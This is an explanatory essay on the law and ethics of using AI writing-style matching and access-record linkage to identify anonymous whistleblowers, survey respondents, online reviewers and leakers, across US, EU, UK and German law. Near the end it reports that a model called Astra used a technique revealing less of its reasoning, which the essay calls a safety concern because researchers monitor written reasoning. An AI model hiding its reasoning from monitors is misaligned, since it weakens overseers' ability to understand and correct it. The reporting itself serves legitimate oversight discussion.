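Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 requires the audit committee of a company listed on a US stock exchange to set up procedures for "confidential, anonymous submission" of employees' concerns about questionable accounting or auditing. A report about duplicate invoices could well qualify. The section doesn't address companies that accept an anonymous submission and then try to trace it. Arguably, a hotline isn't meaningfully anonymous if its operator matches every report against staff emails. But stock exchanges enforce the requirement through their listing rules, and the Act gives employees no express right to sue over it.

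Whistleblowers at public companies can sue over retaliation under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In *Halliburton, Inc. v. Administrative Review Board* (2014), the Fifth Circuit considered whether naming a whistleblower counts as retaliation. Anthony Menendez, who worked in accounting at the oil-services company Halliburton, complained about how it recorded revenue, both to management and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. When the SEC began to investigate, Halliburton inferred from his internal complaint that he was its source. The company then emailed his colleagues, telling them to keep certain documents because the SEC was looking into "the allegations of Mr. Menendez". His colleagues began to avoid him and generally refused to work with him.

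The Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board found that Halliburton unlawfully retaliated against Menendez by revealing his identity, and the appeals court agreed. Under the causation test summarised in Justia's *Halliburton, Inc. v. Administrative Review Board, Dept. of Labor* (2014), Menendez had to show that his protected conduct was a contributing factor in the company's action against him. He didn't have to show that Halliburton wanted to punish him. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that section 806 doesn't require proof of retaliatory intent, so an analyst who circulates a whistleblower's name "for information" can't defend herself by saying she meant no harm.

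Halliburton had identified Menendez by comparing the SEC's inquiry with a complaint the company already had, a form of linkage done by people. The company was liable for telling his colleagues, and the court didn't treat the inference itself as the violation. If Halliburton's lawyers hadn't shared their conclusion, he would have had no case on these facts.

Even the narrower holding is open to dispute. Crowell & Moring's *Fifth Circuit Rejects En Banc Rehearing of Halliburton Decision* (2015) reports that the court's judges voted 8 to 7 against rehearing the case. Three of the dissenters wrote that under the court's earlier decisions, neither disclosing a whistleblower's name nor ostracism by colleagues could by itself be retaliation. The Fifth Circuit covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow its decisions.

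SEC Rule 21F-17 comes closer to covering a search for a reporter's identity. It forbids anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. The SEC has mostly used it against confidentiality agreements, but in 2022 it applied the rule to David Hansen, a co-founder of the software company NS8, who had helped cut off an employee's access to company systems after the employee raised concerns. Commissioner Hester Peirce objected that this hadn't impeded anyone from talking to the SEC.

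An employer that compares writing styles to find out who tipped off the SEC could face the same charge, since staff who hear about the search may decide not to talk to the agency. The argument for a charge is weaker if the report went only to the company's own hotline. No published SEC case seems to have treated a search for an anonymous reporter as a breach of the rule by itself.

Running the comparison may hurt the employer in a later retaliation case, even if it is legal. An employee who sues under section 806 has to show that the employer knew or suspected she was the whistleblower. If she reported anonymously, the company can normally deny this. That denial would be very hard to believe if the assistant's log listed her name at the top of a ranking dated three weeks before she lost her job.

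### Safety reports inside AI companies

These laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, which is a problem for people who work on new technology. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a June 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help them because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

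California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to provide an internal process for anonymous reports. The act covers employees who believe in good faith that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), the developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response, and give its officers and directors quarterly summaries of reports. An anonymous reporter needs a way to receive the monthly updates, so in practice the law calls for a two-way channel.

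*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed the group that the law protects. One of the changes removed contractors, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The final version covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

This restriction also makes it easier to identify a reporter. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, 60 of whom have such jobs, and the best stylistic match has a likelihood ratio of 10. By the formula used for Marta, the probability that this person wrote the report is about 0.5% if anybody on staff could have written it, and 14% if only the 60 could have. Many safety researchers also publish papers, so a model may have learned to recognise their writing during training. An AI developer's safety staff may therefore be among the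 easiest employees to identify, and their employer has models capable of doing it.

SB 53 bans retaliation but doesn't expressly forbid a developer from trying to identify someone who used the anonymous process. A court might decide that employees can't "anonymously disclose" anything through a process whose operator analyses each report to identify its author. No published decision appears to have addressed this. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the new provisions extend California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. That law covers all industries, so a developer's other employees can still rely on it when they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law.

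There is no federal equivalent yet. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan Senate bill, went to committee in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations, including a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to public safety. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and that it was still pending on 5 November. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The bill's main protection is a ban on retaliation, so an employer that matched a report to an employee's writing style and did nothing with the result would probably not violate it.

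Federal law could also displace California's. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would turn the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. That description comes from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft the bill came from. It is too early to tell whether the anonymous channel would survive. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party's plans for AI are still unclear.

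### When the assistant names the wrong person

A stylistic match will sometimes point to an employee who reported nothing. If a manager punishes her for the report, the law protects her only if it covers people wrongly believed to be whistleblowers.

Australia's ban on victimisation protects an employee wrongly identified as the reporter, because it applies when somebody causes harm out of a belief or suspicion that a person made a qualifying disclosure. California's section 1102.5 likewise covers retaliation based on the employer's belief. Sarbanes-Oxley is less clear. Section 806 refers to lawful acts "done by the employee", and a wrongly identified employee has not reported anything, although the Department of Labor's procedures accept an employer's suspicion as evidence that it knew about a report. The EU directive also protects colleagues connected to the reporter, but it is unclear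 whether that includes someone whose only connection is a similar writing style.

UK whistleblower law protects a worker who "has made" a protected disclosure. A colleague wrongly identified as the reporter could claim ordinary unfair dismissal if she lost her job and had worked there long enough. If she only missed a promotion, she might have no whistleblowing claim, although the real reporter would have had one.

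## What protects a survey answer or an employer review

Whistleblower law probably doesn't cover the comment about the rota, or most other critical survey answers and employer reviews. Their writers have to rely on more general law, including data protection law, labour law, the law on broken promises, and the procedures courts follow before ordering a website to name someone.

### Is a survey comment personal data?

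The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, considered how this applies to comments in a case that resembles a staff survey. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) describes how the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, and invited them to comment through online forms. Mondaq reports that the SRB then sent 1,104 forms to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key to the codes.

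A lower court had ruled that a regulator can't simply presume that an opinion relates to the person who expressed it (JD Supra, *EU General Court annuls EDPS decision*). The Court of Justice disagreed, ruling that an opinion is inherently information about whoever expresses it, and so counts as that person's data (law firm EM Law, 2025). Whether the author is identifiable depends on who holds the comments. They were still personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but might not be for a recipient with no realistic way to find out who wrote them. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

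A survey vendor that can link answers to employees is in the SRB's position. An employer without that link is in a position closer to Deloitte's, unless it has another realistic way to identify people. The invented company arguably does, because it has an archive of chat messages and an assistant that can compare them with the comments.

The GDPR would apply to the comparison even if the comments were anonymous, because the chat messages are personal data about 12 named people. The result, "Marta probably wrote this", is also personal data because it is information about Marta, whether or not it's true. She can ask the company for a copy and have an error corrected, but she'd first have to suspect that the record exists.

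### Using the answers for a new purpose

An organisation that collects personal data for one purpose generally can't reuse it for an incompatible one. To judge compatibility under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, it must consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, what could happen to the people concerned, and what safeguards exist. The invented company collected comments to learn how its teams were doing, and promised anonymity. Using the comments to identify critics would break that promise and could get those people fired, so the two purposes are almost certainly incompatible. The employees' consent could permit the new use, but European regulators doubt that people can freely refuse their employer.

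The company also needs a lawful basis for the comparison. It would probably claim a legitimate interest. It would then have to show that it needs the data to pursue that interest and that the employees' interests don't outweigh its own. Running a fair rota is a legitimate interest, but the company can fix the rota without knowing who complained about it. It would have a better case if a comment contained a threat to hurt someone.

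The Court of Justice also ruled on what organisations must tell people. According to eucrim, a site that covers EU law, this duty depends on the collecting organisation's position when it gathers the data. The organisation must therefore disclose that it may share coded data even if the recipient can't identify anyone, according to the National Law Review. An employer that plans to send comments to an AI supplier should say so before staff answer. If it later decides to use the comments for another purpose, such as working out who wrote the critical ones, Article 13 requires it to tell staff about that purpose before it starts.

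Finally, Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks, before any processing likely to put people at high risk. In their guidelines, European regulators list nine warning signs and say that two are usually enough to require an assessment. The comparison has at least three. It combines datasets collected for different purposes, uses new technology, and concerns employees, whom the regulators consider vulnerable because of their employer's power over them.

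Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the GDPR's basic principles. Employees can also claim compensation, but only if they prove that the breach harmed them.

### Is writing style biometric data?

The GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data, such as fingerprints. PANELFIT's *Biometric data* quotes the definition, which covers personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm their unique identification. Turning chat messages into a Delta score or a learned representation seems to count as technical processing. It is less clear whether writing style counts as a behavioural characteristic, and whether it identifies anyone uniquely.

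On one reading, whether data is biometric depends on the purpose of the processing. Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)* argues that a characteristic becomes biometric data only when somebody processes it by specific means aimed at unique identification. On this view, an employer that measures writing style to identify a writer is processing biometric data. Computer scientists often use the term this broadly. Roman Yampolskiy and Venu Govindaraju's classification of behavioural biometrics, cited in Krausová's *Online Behavior Recognition* (2018), includes the authorship of texts.

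The narrower reading depends on how reliably the characteristic identifies people. Bulgakova (2026), in *Behavioural characteristics as an object of personal data protection*, argues that digitally generated behavioural data generally don't allow stable identification. Writing style varies with genre and topic, and AI editing can remove much of it. Helbing's own examples of behavioural characteristics are voice, gait and hand movement when signing, which all involve the body, unlike word choice.

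For a short survey comment, the narrower reading seems more convincing. In the earlier calculation, a likelihood ratio of 10 left a 52% chance that somebody other than Marta had written the comment, so it didn't uniquely identify her. The argument is weaker for a long text by someone a model can reliably recognise. The Court of Justice doesn't appear to have decided the question.

If style is biometric data, Article 9 prohibits using it to identify someone uniquely unless a listed exception applies, and a legitimate interest isn't on the list. If style isn't biometric data, the company must still meet the ordinary rules, and the invented comparison probably doesn't. Article 9 may also apply if a comment reveals, for example, an illness or union membership.

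### Works councils in Germany

In Germany, employees can have a say through their elected works council before the company installs the tool. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical devices "designed" to monitor behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read this to include any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An assistant that can search a named employee's messages would very likely qualify. If the employer and the council can't agree on its use, a conciliation board decides.

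The right has limits. In 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did in them. The HR assistant is different because the employer controls it and receives its answers.

A works council could insist on an agreement that bans matching survey comments to names and lets the council inspect the AI assistant's logs. The council could then enforce the ban without any employee having to admit to writing a comment. But the right to insist on this exists only where staff have elected a council, and many smaller companies have none.

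### Complaining together under US labour law

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It covers most private-sector workers but excludes supervisors. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, describes a case involving an anonymous letter in its collection *Protected Concerted Activity*. Staff at an urgent care centre used the letter to ask the owner to reconsider a 10% pay cut and to suggest other ways to save money. Within a month, two employees who had written and edited the letter lost their jobs. The Board ordered full back pay and offers of reinstatement.

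The Act also limits how an employer can try to find out who made a complaint. NLRB's *Interfering with employee rights (Section 7 & 8(a)(1))* lists interrogating and spying on pro-union employees as unlawful responses to a union campaign. In *Pain Relief Centers*, the NLRB found that an employer had broken the law by coercively questioning medical assistants about joint complaints they and their colleagues had made.

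Even relevant questions can be unlawful. In *Guess?, Inc*, a company's lawyer had asked an employee under oath who else was at a union hall. An administrative judge saw no violation, but the NLRB overruled him in 2003, holding that the employer's need for the information had to outweigh employees' interest in keeping it confidential. An employer that wants to know who wrote a joint complaint about the rota would have trouble meeting that test, although the Board developed it for questions in legal proceedings rather than for software.

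An employer can also break the law by making employees think it is watching them. In a case that the law firm Proskauer describes, an employer repeatedly told a worker that he had been flagged as the person behind a union campaign, without saying how it knew. The Board considered this an unlawful impression of surveillance. ArentFox Schiff's *Omaha! Omaha! NLRB ‘Audibles’ ALJ Decision* describes a similar Board finding about a meatpacking company whose workers had no union. A manager who tells Marta "we know it was you" after a style match could be liable on the same grounds.

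A secret comparison is harder to challenge because the employer questions no one and gives no one the impression of being watched, though it might still count as spying. In 2022 the Board's general counsel urged it to restrict electronic monitoring that could deter protected activity, but her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025. No published decision appears to address style matching.

Section 7 doesn't protect purely personal complaints. Miller Plastic argued that an employee it had fired was merely "griping" when he criticised its response to Covid-19. The NLRB disagreed, and the Third Circuit upheld its finding that his complaints were protected but sent part of the case back. The comment about the rota refers to "those of us who cover the Porto client", which makes it sound like a group complaint. The writer's case would be stronger if she had discussed the rota with those colleagues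 first. Someone who writes only that her manager ignores her emails probably can't rely on section 7.

### Can an employee enforce the promise?

In the United States, an employer's promise of anonymity may not be a contract, especially if the staff handbook says that company policies aren't binding. But courts sometimes enforce a promise that somebody reasonably relied on, under the doctrine of promissory estoppel. In 1982 Dan Cohen, who worked for a political campaign in Minnesota, gave two newspapers damaging information about a rival candidate after their reporters promised not to name him. The editors printed his name anyway, and his employer fired him the same day. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that press freedom didn't bar his claim. Minnesota's highest court later upheld damages of $200,000.

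A survey respondent who lost her job after a similar promise could make the same argument. One whose manager only became colder towards her would struggle to prove a loss. In England, she might also argue that the company had breached the duty of trust and confidence that courts read into every employment contract, but she'd usually have to resign to gain much from it.

A claim for misrepresentation depends more on when the company decided to match comments to names. If it already planned to do so when it promised anonymity, it lied, but if it thought of the idea a month later, its statement may have been true at the time.

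US consumer law prohibits deceptive practices, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises. This applies more clearly to a review site's promise to its users than to an employer's promise to its staff, because the law mainly protects consumers. But the Commission has brought data-security cases involving employees' records, including one against the education company Chegg. Individuals can't sue under the federal law.

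The wording of a privacy promise matters too. In 2000, Yahoo's privacy policy said that it wouldn't disclose users' identities "as a general rule" but reserved the right to do so when someone might be causing injury, so a user could hardly claim that Yahoo had promised complete anonymity.

### How US courts decide whether to name a reviewer

A company that wants a website to identify an anonymous critic usually sues the unknown person as "John Doe" and sends the site a subpoena. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division (2001), set out an influential test for such requests in a case brought by the software company Dendrite. Someone calling himself "xxplrr" had written on a Yahoo message board that Dendrite was changing its accounting to boost earnings and that its president was failing to find a buyer for the company. Dendrite said this was false and defamatory. The court listed four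 requirements:

1. The company must try to notify the writer, including by posting on the same message board, and allow time to object.
2. It must identify the exact statements it is suing over.
3. It must have a valid legal claim and produce evidence for each part of it.
4. The court must weigh the writer's right to speak anonymously against the strength of the case and the company's need for the name.

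Dendrite didn't get the name because it hadn't shown that the posts had harmed it.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted a simpler test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), after a town councillor sued over two posts by "Proud Citizen", one of which accused him of "obvious mental deterioration". A lower court had required only that he sue in good faith. The Supreme Court required him to notify the writer and produce enough evidence to survive summary judgment, when a judge can reject a case without a trial. The Digital Media Law Project notes that he needed evidence only on points within his control. He lost, largely because readers would probably take the posts as opinion. *The First Amendment Right to Anonymous Speech* (Jones, 2005) quotes the court's warning that a plaintiff who learns a critic's name and then drops the lawsuit "can simply seek revenge or retribution".

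In *ZL Technologies v. Doe* (2017), the California Court of Appeal applied similar principles to employer reviews. ZL, which sells email-archiving software, sued over seven Glassdoor reviews that described nepotism, high staff turnover and a chief executive who humiliated people. The trial judge compared the reviews to writing on bathroom walls and refused to order Glassdoor to name the writers. The appeals court reversed because each review stated or implied facts that ZL could try to prove false. It required reasonable efforts to notify the reviewers and a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to win if nobody contradicts it, but not the final balancing step from *Dendrite*.

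The court said that even "slight evidence" can be enough to meet this standard, and ZL had submitted only its complaint and the attached reviews. But employers don't always meet it. Earlier that year, another California appeals court refused to make Glassdoor identify a reviewer whom the games company Machine Zone had accused of revealing confidential information. According to Proskauer's *Glassdoor, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2017), Machine Zone hadn't shown that the review disclosed any. The court also allowed Glassdoor to defend the reviewer's interests.

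Courts apply different rules in other kinds of cases. In the Zuru lawsuit, the American judge applied New Zealand's defamation law because the toy company planned to sue there, according to Fortune. *Court Orders Glassdoor to Reveal Reviewers' Identities* (Smith, 2017) describes a criminal case in which a court ordered Glassdoor to identify eight users to a grand jury investigating wire fraud.

### Disclosure orders in England

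English courts can make a website identify a user by granting a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a 1974 case. The applicant must show that somebody has arguably committed a legal wrong, that it needs the name to seek a remedy, and that the website was involved, even innocently. The judge then decides whether disclosure is proportionate. When Sheffield Wednesday football club sought the names of fans who had criticised its management online in 2007, the judge ordered disclosure for the more serious allegations but refused it for posts that were merely abusive or that readers would take as jokes.

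In *Totalise v. Motley Fool* (2001), the Court of Appeal was concerned that the person with the most to lose isn't at these hearings, and that the website may just want to get out of the dispute cheaply. The judges suggested that the site could tell the user about the application and pass on any objection.

### What a private AI match skips

None of these procedures applies if the employer doesn't ask a court for help. The table compares them with a private match.

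| | Notice to the writer | What the company must show | Separate balancing of interests | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendrite | Required | Evidence for each part of its claim | Yes | Judge |
| Cahill | Required | Enough evidence to survive summary judgment | No | Judge |
| ZL Technologies | Required | A prima facie case | No | Judge |
| Norwich Pharmacal | The court can ask for it | An arguable wrong and a need for the name | Yes | Judge |
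| Private AI match | None built in | Nothing | No | Employer |

In Europe, data protection law may require an employer to give notice and weigh its interests against the writer's before it privately matches an anonymous survey answer or review to a person. But the employer carries out both steps itself, and a regulator may never check.

After the trial judge turned it down, ZL looked for other ways to identify its reviewers and found none. A company with a large email archive could now ask an AI assistant to compare the reviews with its staff's messages. The reviewers would have no chance to object that they had only expressed opinions. A style match would also be less reliable than a website's records, because it only ranks candidates, while the records can lead to a particular account or device.

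The First Amendment right to speak anonymously restricts the government, including courts that issue orders, but not private employers. The Dendrite court noted that New Jersey's constitution also protects speech from "unreasonably restrictive and oppressive conduct by private entities", but the state's courts have mainly applied this to the owners of places such as shopping centres.

Marta could challenge the match in court if the company then sued her by name, but no judge would see the evidence if the company just passed her over for promotion.

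## Legitimate attribution and illegitimate unmasking

The comparison that picked out Marta could also help a historian work out who wrote an unsigned pamphlet from the 1780s. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the writer is alive or what somebody plans to do with the name. The thesis *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) uses authorship attribution to link potential online traffickers on platforms such as darknet forums and escort marketplaces. A violent ex-partner could use the same method to find a sex worker who had changed her name and phone number.

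Whether an attribution is legitimate therefore has to depend on the circumstances. The thesis includes ethical guidelines first published as *Responsible Guidelines for Authorship Attribution Tasks in NLP* (Saxena, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues, 2025), which rest on four principles: privacy, fairness, transparency and societal impact. They are meant for people who create and use attribution systems in general. Six narrower questions help to judge a single request:

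1. Did anyone promise the writer anonymity, or did the writer reasonably rely on it?
2. What is the identification for?
3. Who authorised it, and by what process?
4. What would happen to the writer?
5. Would a less intrusive step do?
6. Is the evidence good enough for the intended use?

### Why each question matters

People act on promises of anonymity. An employee may criticise her manager in a survey only because the company has promised her anonymity. If the company then identifies her, it has used a false assurance to get her to speak. Writers can also rely on anonymity that nobody has expressly promised, as users do on a forum that has only ever shown usernames. But the reliance has to be reasonable, and nobody owes anonymity to a man who sends threats from a throwaway account, even if he is counting on it.

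The purpose of identifying a writer determines whether there is anything to weigh against the writer's interest in staying anonymous. Preventing an assault is a strong reason to identify someone, but a manager's curiosity is almost no reason at all. The purpose should also limit how the name is used later. A company that identifies someone to prevent an assault shouldn't use the same analysis to decide who gets promoted.

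Authorisation matters because the person who most wants to identify the writer is often the person the text criticises. When Jes Staley was chief executive of Barclays, he tried to trace an anonymous letter that was partly about him. A proper process gives the decision to somebody with no stake in it and leaves a record that others can check. Courts that decide whether to unmask a reviewer often also require notice to the reviewer.

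The likely consequences of identifying an author range from a footnote in a history book to the loss of a career, and a wrong attribution can harm someone who didn't write the text. There is no reason to impose these consequences on anyone if a less intrusive step would achieve the same aim. For example, an auditor can check the invoices to find out whether a supplier billed twice, without knowing who reported it.

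How good the evidence has to be depends on what somebody will do with it. If *p* is the probability that a match is right, *B* the benefit of acting on a correct match and *H* the harm of acting on a wrong one, then acting does more good than harm on average when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or *p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose a survey comment suggests that its writer is suicidal, and a counsellor wants to check on the most likely writer. If a correct match would do nine times as much good as a wrong one would do harm, a probability above 10% is enough. If the company plans to fire the writer of a threat, and a wrong match would do nine times as much harm as a correct one would do good, it needs a probability above 90%. Marta's 48% would justify the counsellor's visit but not the dismissal. Real harms are much harder to put on one scale, but the comparison shows why no single level of accuracy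 is right for every use. If the only aim is to punish a critic, a correct match does no good, so *B* is zero and no probability is high enough.

A request fails if its purpose is retaliation or if a less intrusive step would be enough, however strong the evidence is. A promise of anonymity doesn't always rule out a request, but only a serious and specific danger justifies breaking it.

### Historical texts, coursework and fake reviews

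Hamilton and Madison published their disputed essays under a pseudonym and presumably relied on it. They have been dead for about two centuries, so attribution can't hurt them, and a historian who gets it wrong can publish a correction. Old documents aren't always safe to attribute, though. Attributing an informer's unsigned letters in a 1980s police archive could expose someone whose former neighbours are still alive.

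A student who signs an essay claims to have written it, so a teacher who suspects ghost-writing doesn't break anyone's anonymity by testing that claim. The teacher only needs to check whether the student wrote the essay, not find out who else might have. But the student could be expelled, and a change of style is weak evidence because she may have improved, written in an unfamiliar genre or had an AI correct her grammar. Asking her to explain her argument or show her drafts is less intrusive and probably more informative. A style comparison could reasonably prompt that conversation but shouldn't replace it.

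Suppose one person writes 200 reviews of a hotel and posts them under invented names. The review site can compare the texts for signs of a common author and remove them without learning who that author is. Investigators do similar work on influence operations, in which a government or another group runs many accounts that are meant to look independent. Analysts often look for shared writing patterns and other clues by hand. Shivam (2026), in *LLMs may help fact-checkers track who's behind pseudonymous accounts*, describes how language models could automate much of this work and help find propaganda accounts, bot networks and people who operate several identities.

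In many such cases, it's enough to show that one operator controls the accounts. A platform can then close them, and journalists can report that the apparent public support was staged. Only a further step, such as a prosecution, requires the operator's legal name. But linking the accounts also makes it easier to name the operator, because a real name on one account identifies the person behind all of them. Shivam notes that people could misuse the technique for harassment or doxxing (publishing someone's identity or personal details against their will).

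An honest investigator can also mistake real people for a fake network. Ten employees who review the same company may complain about the same rota in the same office jargon, and some may have had the same AI polish their reviews. Similar style therefore isn't enough to show that one person wrote all the reviews. An investigator should also look for evidence that real colleagues are less likely to produce by chance, such as accounts created within minutes of each other.

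### Threats, harassment and a famous pseudonym

Suppose someone writes in an anonymous workplace survey that they will bring a gun to the office on Friday. The danger to other people outweighs the promise of anonymity, and a company can state this exception before anyone answers. The company should call the police and ask the survey vendor whether a record links the comment to an employee. Such a record is more reliable than writing style, and checking it exposes only one respondent.

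If no record exists, the language may still help. In one kidnapping case, the writer of the ransom note told the victim's family to leave the money on the "devil strip", a term used only around Akron, Ohio, for the grass between pavement and street. A linguist pointed this out. His profile of the writer didn't name anyone, so the police still had to investigate, but they were able to find the writer. In the office, a style comparison could help the police decide whom to speak to first.

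The emergency justifies only the search it requires. It doesn't justify identifying who wrote the other critical comments in the same survey, or telling their manager who they are. The threat also has to be credible, and a comment like "This rota will kill somebody" is almost certainly a complaint about tired staff.

Harassment is similar, although there is usually more time to investigate. If someone keeps sending a colleague abusive anonymous messages, the company hasn't promised the sender anonymity, and the recipient has a strong interest in stopping them. An investigator can start with account records and details in the messages, such as a remark about a dinner that only five people attended. A style match could suggest where to look for more evidence. It would be a poor reason to discipline anyone, because a false accusation of harassment is especially damaging at work and a harasser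 has a motive to imitate someone else. The recipient shouldn't run the comparison herself, because she might confront the wrong person or provoke the harasser to violence.

Journalists sometimes have good reason to name someone who never agreed to it. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) discusses *New York Times* journalist John Carreyrou's attempt to identify Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. Carreyrou concluded that Satoshi is the British computer scientist Adam Back, who denies it. Computerised stylometry gave him unsatisfactory results, so he compared vocabulary, hyphenation mistakes and British spellings by hand, and also relied on coincidences in the two men's lives.

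The public has a legitimate interest in who created a major financial system and who may own a large share of its currency. The newspaper hadn't promised Satoshi anything. But anyone it names could become a target for thieves or kidnappers, even if the name is wrong, and a later correction wouldn't make that person safe again. The evidence therefore needs to be much stronger than a historian would need to attribute a disputed pamphlet, and similar spelling habits aren't nearly enough. The case for naming is also far weaker when the pseudonymous writer has no power. If an employee criticises her company on a forum, her managers may want to know who she is, but the public doesn't need her name to judge what she wrote.

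The invented company's plan to match survey comments to names fails on every question. The company promised its staff anonymity. It wants to know who is critical, and its own managers would authorise the search, leaving the writers without independent protection. The writers could lose promotions. The company could change the rota or ask the whole team about it without knowing who complained. The best match is also slightly more likely to be wrong than right, and even perfect accuracy would fix only that problem.

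### Leaks of trade secrets and safety failures

Leaks are the hardest case. An employee who passes confidential documents to a journalist has usually broken a promise to keep them confidential. The journalist may have offered her anonymity, but her employer hasn't. But the leak may be the only reason the public knows about a danger.

Suppose an engineer sends a competitor the design of an unreleased chip. The employer wants to prevent further losses and can check who opened the file. If it sues the engineer, a court will examine the evidence. This investigation is clearly legitimate. Writing style will hardly matter in it, because access records are much more direct evidence.

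Suppose instead that the engineer tells a reporter that the company sold a product after it failed a safety test. The company may sincerely object to the breach of confidentiality. But if it punishes her, her colleagues will learn to keep quiet about the next failed test. The company can investigate the test without knowing her name, and it will usually know from the published article which test she meant.

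The law makes the two kinds of leak harder to separate than this suggests. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) summarises when EU law may protect someone who goes to the media. She may qualify if she first reported the problem to the company or an authority and nobody acted in time, or if she reasonably believed that the public was in imminent danger or feared that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Most of this depends on what she did and believed beforehand, which the company may be unable to tell from an article. It might have to identify her to learn whether it was allowed to punish her, and by then her managers might know who she is.

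One solution is to give the investigation to somebody outside management, who passes on a name only after concluding that the law doesn't protect the leak. This works only if the investigator is independent and management agrees in advance to accept a report without a name.

### OpenAI's reported leak tool

In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff use a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, staff give it the text of a news article about the company's internal operations. It can search internal documents, emails and Slack messages, and it suggests possible sources of the leak by finding files or channels that contain the published information and showing who had access to them.

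The account comes from one unnamed person. Other outlets repeated it from The Information without independently confirming it. ITC.ua's *OpenAI запустила кастомный ChatGPT, который следит за перепиской работников* (2026) repeats further claims, including that the tool can recognise paraphrased information and shorten an investigation from weeks to minutes. It also says that OpenAI had published no detailed comment on the tool's design or scale, and that nobody had publicly confirmed a dismissal based on its results. OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded to the report since.

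If the account is accurate, the tool uses linkage rather than stylometry. A journalist's article is in the journalist's own words, so it would reveal little about how a source writes unless it quoted the source at length.

Access to a file is also limited evidence of leaking it. If three people could open the file, each deserves a closer look, but any of them might have discussed it with a colleague who then talked to a reporter. If 2,000 people could open it, a list of their names is nearly useless. OpenAI may often have been closer to the second case. In NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), people familiar with the company's practices say that anybody with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects.

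Even appearing on a list of possible sources can bring unwelcome scrutiny. *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (2025) starts from the principle that nobody should appear among the top candidates for other people's texts much more often than chance would predict. A leak tool could break a similar principle without analysing style if it looks for people who had access to the leaked files. It would repeatedly list security engineers and executives' assistants, because they can open more files than most employees.

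Nothing in the published description suggests that the tool treats articles about safety failures differently from articles about trade secrets. OpenAI (2026) does make that distinction, prohibiting staff from revealing trade secrets while recognising their right to make protected disclosures. The two can overlap in a single article, as happened a few months after the tool became public.

### The investigation into the Astra article

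On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. The technique could be a valuable trade secret, but it could also be a safety problem because researchers monitor a model's written reasoning to understand how it makes decisions. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused".

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a republished *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the leak investigation that followed. OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to an outside safety researcher. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three. The article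 doesn't mention the ChatGPT tool, so there is no public evidence that OpenAI used it in this investigation.

*OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (Financial Express, 2026) quotes a statement from OpenAI's research leaders, who say that a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders and never received a written explanation of what they had supposedly mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to the outside researcher, who denies leaking anything to The Information.

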